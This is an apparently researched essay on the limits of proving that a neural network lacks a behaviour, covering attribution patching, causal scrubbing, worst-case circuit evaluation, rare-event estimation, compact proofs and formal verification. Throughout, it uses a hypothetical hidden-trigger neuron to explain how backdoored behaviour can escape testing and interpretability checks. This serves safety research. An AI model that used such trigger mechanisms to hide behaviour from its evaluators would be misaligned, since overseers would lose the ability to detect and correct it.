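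The other cause is that direct and indirect effects cancel, which magnifies small errors in the estimates. For the three worst misses among the neurons, Kramár and colleagues report direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect.

If the neuron with a ratio of 5.35 has a direct effect of the same sign as its total effect, then scaling the total to 1 makes the indirect effects −4.35. Overestimating their size by 23% is enough to bring the estimated total to zero. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 9% is enough. This explanation can't apply to the neuron with a ratio of 0, which has no direct effect, though its indirect paths may have cancelled one another.

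The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

Suppose the model has 36 layers and one later layer carries all of the neuron's indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5.35, while the other 35 estimates remain at zero. The combined estimate is $5.35/35$, or about 0.15. This is well below the true effect of 1, but it may move the neuron high enough in the ranking for someone to patch it.

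AtP\* is attribution patching with both repairs. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the alternatives, and the repairs improved it further. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to differ from pair to pair.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

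Even with either repair, the top of the ranking may still be missing components. Kramár and colleagues add a diagnostic that sets aside the top-ranked components and bounds the largest effect among the rest. In each run, they select components at random, each with a small probability such as 1%, and patch the whole subset at once. For a given component, they compare the average effect $\bar i_+$ of the subsets that contain it with the average effect $\bar i_-$ of those that don't. If effects are additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and every run contributes to the estimate for every component.

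The null hypothesis for each component is that its effect is at least $\theta$ in size. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. A large $t$ means that the measured difference is too small to be consistent with an effect of $\theta$.

Testing millions of hypotheses usually requires a correction because some will be rejected by chance. This test needs no correction because the combined null hypothesis is that *at least one* remaining component has an effect of size $\theta$. Rejecting it requires rejecting the individual null hypothesis for every component, so the largest individual p-value applies to the whole set. The upper confidence bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which we can reject the combined null.

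Suppose each component has a 1% chance of inclusion in each run, so that after 10,000 runs it has been in about 100 subsets. If the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.02. A measured difference of 0.01 then gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.04 for that component. But among a million components, noise alone will produce a few differences of about 0.1, so the bound for the whole set is about 0.13. A hundred times as many runs would reduce that bound to about 0.013.

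In the published tests, the researchers also measured the true effects. In one setting, the diagnostic found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which had no large missed effect, the bound kept falling with more runs.

The bound depends on the components' effects being approximately additive. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with the others. Suppose two units back each other up, so that patching either one alone has no effect but patching both changes the output by 1. With a 1% inclusion probability, the diagnostic estimates an effect of only 0.01 for each unit, which is nearly correct for patching one alone but gives almost no sign of their joint effect.

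The bound also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true, and they suggest that bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the measurements, may be more reliable. But neither method can account for a rare, very large effect that never occurred in the runs.

For safety, the most important limitation is that all the runs use a fixed set of prompt pairs. Some sets had only one pair. Of the larger sets, one had 120 pairs built from six names and another had 100 pairs about choosing "a" or "an". The neuron that adds 20 to a forbidden token's logit when three rare tokens occur together outputs zero on every prompt in the set if none contains all three, so patching it replaces zero with zero. More runs on that set would tighten the bound but never reveal the neuron. Even if the trigger does occur in the set, it may barely affect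 the result, because the bound applies to an average. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to one name.

### Testing everything a circuit leaves out

When researchers propose a circuit, they imply that all the other components *together* make no difference to the task, which is a stronger claim than the one the diagnostic checks. Wang and colleagues' completeness test partly checks it, and their search for bad subsets found large gaps that testing random subsets had missed.

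*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns several such requirements into formal tests, including tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it is minimal. In two of the six published circuits it examines, removing 20% of the connections had little impact. Those two circuits were therefore larger than necessary, but an oversized circuit can still lack a backup or a part that responds to a trigger.

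*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, simultaneously tests everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The hypothesis must specify which parts of the network matter and what each computes. Suppose a network reads three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component checks whether the first number exceeds 3 while another does nothing useful. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researchers can replace the first component's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. They can replace the other component's output with its output on any input. They work back from the network's output, making every replacement the hypothesis allows, and then measure the loss.

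The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On their scale, 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Their account of three important heads recovered between 72% and 88%, depending on how detailed it was. Scores on this scale can look high even when the loss is poor. The 72% result corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while always giving the same probability, whatever the input, would achieve 0.57. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple account recovered 35%, and adding further routes and features raised this to 86%.

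A low score is good evidence that the hypothesis leaves out something that matters, but a high score is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is complete, because the omitted parts may cancel. Suppose three parts of a network add 2, 2 and −2 to the margin of the correct answer, so the total is 2. A hypothesis that lists only the first part predicts the right total. If scrambling the other two makes each contribute zero on average, the scrubbed model keeps its full margin and the hypothesis appears complete. Redwood Research acknowledges this problem and gives the negative name movers in GPT-2 small as an example of parts whose omission can cause it.

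Errors on different inputs can also offset one another, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates. In one example, the task is to add up a list whose last entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network's answer is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis treats the last entry as irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random. The error falls to 0 a quarter of the time, rises to 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise stays at 2. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100% although the network uses the entry every time. The post recommends looking at the errors one by one, which would have exposed the problem.

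Redwood Research proposes strengthening the test with an adversary who adds detail to the hypothesis wherever this most changes the scrubbed model's behaviour. The adversary could point out a suppressing part missing from the hypothesis. But the test can use only inputs in the dataset, so it still can't detect a mechanism that none of them activates. One of the method's developers later wrote that its disappointing results had led the group to give up interpretability research, and that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

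### Scoring a circuit on its worst inputs

An average over inputs can also make a circuit look better than it is. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 reference prompts, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the outputs of everything outside the circuit with those from the reference prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero only when the two are identical.

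| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a sentence with two names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The high averages are partly due to a demanding test, in which the reference prompt could mention a different place and object as well as different names, unlike in the original datasets. The worst cases for the sentences with two names often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. There may be other such cases, since the dataset contained only eight objects. The circuit for years was much more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

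The largest value in a sample can bound a percentile, but not the largest possible value. The chance that 59 independent inputs all fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%, so the largest of 59 values is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The researchers' method needs 31,236 samples to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, and even then the worst thousandth of inputs can have any value. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 independent samples.

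### What a million clean tests allow

The same calculation applies to a model that has passed every test. If the unwanted behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on each input, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

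By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in a million tests could still occur in up to three uses per million, or 3,000 per billion. Lowering the bound to three per billion would take a billion clean tests.

The calculation needs no assumptions about additivity or which circuit is right, because a test of the output includes every path and every cancellation. It does need a detector that catches the behaviour, and if the detector misses half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6,000.

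The bound also assumes that deployment inputs follow the test distribution. If users send the triggering inputs a thousand times as often as they occurred in testing, the bound becomes 3 million events in a billion uses. Someone who knows the trigger can make the behaviour happen every time, and in that case the rule gives no useful bound.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, since both give zero events in any feasible test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to improve on sampling by using the model's internals. Their work comes from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to reason about models without relying only on examples of failure.

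The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of text, such as sequences of random Python tokens ending in a colon. The task was to estimate how often a given token gets the highest logit. Running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) gave the true probabilities, and the tokens selected had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use only about $2^{16}$ model calls (65,536), so plain sampling would usually miss the token.

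Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution $q$ that makes the token more likely, then correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

An input that is a thousand times as common under $q$ as under $p$ thus counts a thousandth as much. One version, ITGIS, uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. The other, MHIS, changes tokens one at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that have a joint effect.

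The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples, so they don't need to find an input that produces the token. Gaussian logit difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the vector just before unembedding into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each sample with the second part from every other sample. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the token.

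The table gives each method's average loss, where lower is better. For plain sampling, it gives the loss of the best constant guess, since sampling provides almost no information in this range.

| Model | Plain sampling | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

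With this measure, a loss of 1.5 means an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, so the best methods are clearly better than plain sampling but still imprecise. The scores are also somewhat too favourable, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities for a behaviour too rare to measure.

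A serious weakness of importance sampling for claims of absence is that it gives an estimate of zero if it never finds a triggering input. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but it's easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. Cases like this are one reason they remain interested in extrapolation, even though importance sampling did better. Another is that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a behaviour without first finding an example of it.

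Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and distributions but scored the estimates without the adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

Their own method breaks a rare event into steps, so that a probability of $10^{-9}$ could become nine steps with a probability of one tenth each. It starts with vectors from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer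 models and about the same as QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD scored better. For a safety claim, an overestimate causes a false alarm while an underestimate can hide a real danger, so QLD's bias may be preferable to the new method's scatter.

Parulekar and Liu also describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) that needs no samples. It approximates the distribution of activity layer by layer, and can outperform sampling on rare events. So far it covers wide MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs, which are much easier to analyse than a trained transformer.

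None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper bound, and a hidden trigger could defeat each of them. The three-token neuron is inactive on almost every text, so its contribution would be missing from the vectors that QLD recombines, and a distribution fitted to those vectors would barely reflect it. The benchmark is also limited to single tokens, which a developer could block. Harmful behaviour usually spans many tokens, and the tokens in real text aren't drawn independently.

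To handle differences between testing and deployment, Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. In principle, this could even prove that no input produces the behaviour. Any input that does would add its own probability to the behaviour's total probability, so if that total is lower than the probability of the least likely input, no such input exists. But there are about $10^{9623}$ possible inputs of 2,048 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-9623}$, while the benchmark only covers probabilities down to $10^{-9}$.

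## Worst-case proofs built from path decompositions

A path decomposition can sometimes support a much tighter worst-case guarantee than the path norm gives. Researchers use the decomposition to sort the inputs into groups, then prove that the worst case in each group is acceptable. The clearest example is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose task is small enough for the researchers to compare every guarantee with the true value.

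### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layer, so its logits are the sum of the direct path's term and the head's term. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average, which leaves about 13,000 errors per model. A typical model therefore makes some errors, but a proof can still put an upper bound on their number.

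The separate paths show how the models work. The head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to. In its table, the entries that raise a number's own logit are on average about 22 higher than the others. The direct path's entries are much smaller, and the order of the numbers makes little difference.

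Small terms can still change the output in close cases. If the input contains 50 once and 49 three times, the head gives 50 a weight of about 0.53 and the three 49s a combined weight of 0.47. With average table entries, copying puts 50 ahead by only about 1.5 logits. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, so they could reverse this lead. A proof must either show that they don't or count the input as a possible error.

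### Grouping the inputs

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. A mistaken account of how the model works can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The simplest program runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and the longest inputs the researchers had enough compute to check this way were four numbers long.

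The path decomposition makes most of these runs unnecessary. To see why, ignore the order of the numbers for now, and fix the last number, the correct answer $m$ and some wrong answer $k$. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the direct path favours $k$ over $m$, and let $\mu(t)$ be the amount by which the OV table favours $k$ over $m$ when the head attends to the number $t$. If $s(t)$ is the attention score of $t$, the model puts $k$ ahead of $m$ when

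$$\delta + \frac{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}\,\mu(t_j)}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}} > 0.$$

Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, turns this into

$$\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}\big(\delta + \mu(t_j)\big) > 0.$$

Each number in the input now contributes its own term, and these terms add up. For example, the sum of the terms for (20, 30, 50, 10) is exactly the average of the sums for (20, 20, 50, 10) and (30, 30, 50, 10). If both of those sums are negative, so is their average. A model that is right on the two simpler inputs must therefore also be right on the mixed one, so we don't need to run the model on the mixed input to check.

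Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible arrangements. The proof assumes the worst order. It is called the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and proves an average accuracy of 0.9531.

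As an absence claim, this means that the model gives a wrong answer on at most 4.7% of the inputs, or about 787,000. The model gets most of these inputs right, but they are counted because one of the simpler relatives failed on them or because the worst order would have caused a failure.

The proof guarantees a correct answer on each of the other 16 million inputs, so it establishes a universal claim over a smaller domain. It gives no guarantee for the remaining 787,000, and someone looking for a wrong answer would start there. A model with a single error has an accuracy of $1 - 1/64^4$, or about 0.99999994, so an accuracy bound can rule out every error only if it exceeds that value.

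### Cheaper proofs and their worst cases

Of the 102 proof strategies, 100 are meant to avoid even the cubic number of checks by setting whatever they leave unexplained to its worst possible value. An ordinary ablation would set it to zero or an average instead.

For example, the direct path depends on the last number. The researchers find the worst contribution it could make for any last number and add it in every case, instead of checking the path against every possible largest number. They also treat all numbers well below the largest as one group. Because the head attends very little to such numbers, assuming the worst OV entry among them usually weakens the bound only slightly.

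The worst cases may be incompatible with one another. Suppose we want the minimum of $f(y) + g(y,z)$, where $f(y) = -10y$, $g(y,z) = 10y + z$, $y$ is 0 or 1, and $z$ is 0 or 0.1. The sum is just $z$, so its minimum is 0. But minimising the two functions separately gives $-10 + 0 = -10$, because $f$ is smallest at $y = 1$ and $g$ is smallest at $y = 0$.

One remedy is to move the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $10y + 0.05$, into the first function. That function then equals 0.05 for every $y$, and the remainder is at least $-0.05$. The bound is therefore 0, which is the correct value. Choosing what to move takes some knowledge of the model, since moving this average helps only if $g$ varies mostly with $y$.

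The table shows how much the choice of proof matters. The accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and the last column gives the number of inputs on which an error remains possible.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Possible errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | 13,000 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
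| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | 10.9 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 | 6.2 million |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 | 16.8 million |

The last two rows simplify the direct path in the same way but bound the resulting error differently. The better bound limits how much the error can vary within a row of the table, since only differences between logits matter. The cruder bound uses singular values alone and guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 inputs. Both rows use the same models, so a guarantee close to zero may reflect a poor proof rather than a poor model.

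The tightness of the guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true, since the largest singular value of the attention table is about 620 times the second largest. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models in which this ratio was higher.

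### How small errors compound

Some of these simplifications fail even in a one-layer model. The attention table is a product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true value, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

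A product of scalars shows why depth makes this worse. Suppose a network multiplies $L$ factors that should each be 1, but each may be off by up to 0.1. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and the product is off by

$$1.1^L - 1.$$

The worst-case deviation is 0.46 for four factors and 44 for forty. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be $0.1$ or $-0.1$, the typical deviation is $\sqrt{1.01^L - 1}$, or about 0.2 for four factors and 0.7 for forty. For forty factors, the worst case is more than sixty times the typical one.

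A proof can't rely on the typical case unless someone shows why the errors don't reinforce each other. The only known way to show this may be to multiply out the matrices, which is the work the simplification was meant to avoid. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. If so, better interpretability tools would not be enough to extend such proofs to deep models.

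### Proofs for nonlinear layers

The models that find the largest number have no MLP layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) bounded the behaviour of an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons, in a transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 59 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 59). The attention weights are fixed at one half, so the MLP layer does the interesting part of the computation.

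The model represents each number as an angle, at a few frequencies $k$. Each neuron adds something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 59, so this integral favours the correct answer.

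The proof limits how far the rectangles can be from the curve. After the researchers separate off the linear part of the ReLU, the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2, so the curve changes by at most $2d$ within a distance $d$ of the point where a neuron samples it. Adding up these limits gives one bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

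For the four main frequencies of one model, the bound on the relative error is between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true errors are only 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 is better than no explanation, but this one limits the error in a single part of the computation and doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are right. Yip and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the bounds and the true errors to cancellation, which they don't know how to compute efficiently. The rectangles overcount where they overlap and undercount where they leave gaps, and these errors partly offset each other.

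They also found that a smaller component matters when the main one is weak. The main frequencies' contribution to the logits is proportional to $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. The same neurons carry a weaker signal at twice the frequency, which supports the correct answer on exactly those pairs. Someone who ignored this signal as negligible would wrongly predict that the model is unreliable there. In another model, the ignored signal could just as well favour a wrong answer.

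Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy guarantees for networks with a ReLU layer. They trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which gives 14,400 possible inputs, and every network was correct on all of them.

The proof replaces each network with an idealised version that follows the proposed explanation exactly. In this version, the scores depend only on how a candidate answer relates to the correct one, so a single run gives the correct answer's lead for all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the correct answer must still lead by at least 2 in the real network.

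For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and took about a third as long as running every input. For one of them it guaranteed 100%, which proves, from an account of the network's mechanism, that it is right on every input. But for about half of the networks the guarantee was 0%, although these networks never made a mistake either.

Inspection showed that many of the networks with a guarantee of 0% departed from the proposed mechanism, so the failures helped identify where the explanation did not apply. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Experiments that intervened on the networks' internals had been less able to distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew the earlier explanation was false, the results still supported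 that explanation.

### Verifying a continuous region

In all these tasks, the inputs can be listed, but an image whose pixels can take any value in a range has infinitely many versions, so testing them all is impossible. Researchers in neural network verification have built general-purpose programs for this case. A user specifies a region of inputs (the domain) and a set of unsafe outputs (which defines the threshold), and the program tries to prove the universal claim that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output.

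For the earlier network $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between 1 and 2, the program can replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ and prove that the output is exactly zero. For $x$ between $-3$ and 2, it can split the region at zero and solve each part separately, which gives a minimum output of $-3$.

If $u$ neurons can switch within the region, a proof may have to consider up to $2^u$ combinations. Programs therefore often replace the neurons with simpler upper and lower bounds, which is faster but can leave a true claim unproved.

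In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to find circuits with guarantees of this type. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the proposed circuit is fixed at zero. The verifier must then prove that the two sets of outputs differ by no more than a tolerance $\delta$ anywhere in a small region around the chosen images.

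They compared these circuits with ones chosen by testing sampled inputs. They used networks that classify digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and one that processes images from a taxiing aircraft. Depending on the network, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while all the verified circuits did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling.

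A related guarantee covers the replacement values. The verifier lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in the region, and proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's. Among circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements, between 33% and 63% passed this test. The verified circuits took up to 90 minutes each.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can seem as small as possible when it isn't. Suppose three components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing only one copy changes the output, which suggests that both are needed, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit passes both tests and the replacement values come from a large enough set.

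A guarantee about a circuit can help show that a network lacks a behaviour. If the circuit's score for an unwanted output stays below $\tau - \delta$ throughout the region, and is always within $\delta$ of the network's score there, then the network's score stays below $\tau$. This holds only within the region, which here consists of slight variations on particular images. The region usually excludes pictures of other things and the same picture taken from another angle.

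The networks in these experiments come from standard verifier benchmarks, including those of an annual competition. They are image models far smaller than current language models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Parameter count alone doesn't set this limit, because fewer neurons can switch on a smaller input region. A large network can be easy to verify on a tiny region even when a much smaller one is infeasible to verify on a wide region.

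### Certifying that a circuit is stable

The similarly named *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee. Adding or removing a few examples can change the circuit that a search finds, so the paper certifies that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of such edits to the dataset.

Their method deletes each example at random with probability $p$, runs the search on what remains and repeats this many times. If the search selects a component in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, the component is in the circuit. If the search leaves it out that often, it is outside the circuit. Otherwise, the method makes no decision. The result then holds for any

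$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5. The reason is that all five affected examples are missing from $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the runs, and the edits can't change what happens in those. At most 41% of the runs can change, so a component that appeared in more than 95% of them still appears in more than half.

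On image models, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unusual images, so stability seems to be a sign of quality. But it isn't evidence that the model lacks a behaviour. A search that returned the same circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable, however badly that circuit described the model. And if no example contains the trigger for a behaviour, the search may leave out the responsible component every time, and the method will then certify that the component is outside the circuit.

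### When every path is visible

Noise, looseness or computing time has limited the proofs so far, and better methods might reduce these problems. A more basic obstacle appears even in networks with one hidden layer, a few thousand paths and no noise.

Consider a logical formula over variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and an assignment of values satisfies it if every clause is true. For each clause $c$, build one neuron that computes

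$$u_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{number of true terms in } c).$$

In the example clause, the number of true terms is $x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3$, so the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. It outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Now let the network's output be

$$f(x) = 1 - \sum_c u_c(x).$$

The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 or less if any clause is false. It is therefore positive exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so proving that the output is never positive means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

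A formula with two variables and four clauses is small enough to check by hand:

| Clause | Neuron | Input on which the neuron outputs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | (0, 0) |
| $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 1) |
| not $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 0) |
| not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | (1, 1) |

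Each of the four possible inputs activates exactly one neuron, so the output is always 0. If we delete the last neuron, the output becomes 1 on the input (1, 1) and stays 0 on the others.

With 300 variables and 1,200 clauses of three terms each, the network has 3,600 paths from its inputs to its output. Every weight is 1 or −1, and the complete expansion is short enough to print. But there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ inputs, and as few as one of them may make the output positive. Every neuron can be 0 on some input, so bounding each path separately gives at best $f(x) \le 1$, which doesn't rule out a positive output. Whether the output can be positive depends on whether all 1,200 neurons can be 0 on the same input.

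The problem is still hard when each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but the network needs an extra penalty for each variable. Without the penalties, setting every input to one half turns off every neuron that represents a clause with three terms, so the output is positive even when no assignment satisfies the formula. Subtracting $\min(x_i, 1-x_i)$ for each variable fixes this and takes two more ReLU neurons per variable. The sum of these penalties, $s$, is the total distance from $x$ to the nearest assignment of zeros and ones. If that assignment makes some clause false, the clause's neuron outputs at least $1 - s$ at $x$, so the network's output is at most $1 - (1 - s) - s = 0$. The output is therefore positive somewhere in the region exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

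Verifiers for continuous regions therefore have the same problem. Hadad and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that ReLU networks can be verified exactly. Any method that does this can also decide whether a formula is satisfiable, so in the worst case it is at least as slow as the fastest method for deciding satisfiability.

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For satisfiability, that proof is a satisfying assignment. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a proof. If every unsatisfiable formula had one, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, then in any proof system, some networks that never produce a positive output have no short proof of this fact.

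This result is about the hardest cases. Modern solvers often do well on large practical formulas, and networks aren't normally trained to encode difficult logic. But a general claim that seeing every path is enough to certify that a behaviour is absent must also hold for networks that do encode it, and for them it probably fails.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

There may be a reason why a trained network never shows some behaviour, and that reason might be short, even though many arbitrary networks have none. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this hope into a precise conjecture. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

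The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates that never map two different inputs to the same output. A circuit $C$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros. This is an absence claim over those $2^{2n}$ inputs.

If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of breaking the property, so the chance that none of them does would be about

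$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this is around $10^{-445}$. A circuit that has the property therefore probably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, which fully explains why it has the property.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program $V$ that takes a circuit and an explanation, and either accepts or rejects. Every circuit with property $P$ must have an explanation that $V$ accepts and whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit. For 99% of random circuits, $V$ must also reject every possible explanation.

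An earlier version used the property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. The researchers dropped it partly because a program could pass by testing a few random inputs, with no explanation. In the current version, only about one relevant input in $2^n$ breaks the property in a typical random circuit, so random testing is unlikely to find such an input when $n$ is large.

The 99% figure separates the conjecture from the problem of the previous kind of network. If $V$ had to reject *every* circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Since $V$ need only reject 99% of random circuits, it can wrongly accept some circuits, so an accepted explanation is evidence of the property but not a proof.

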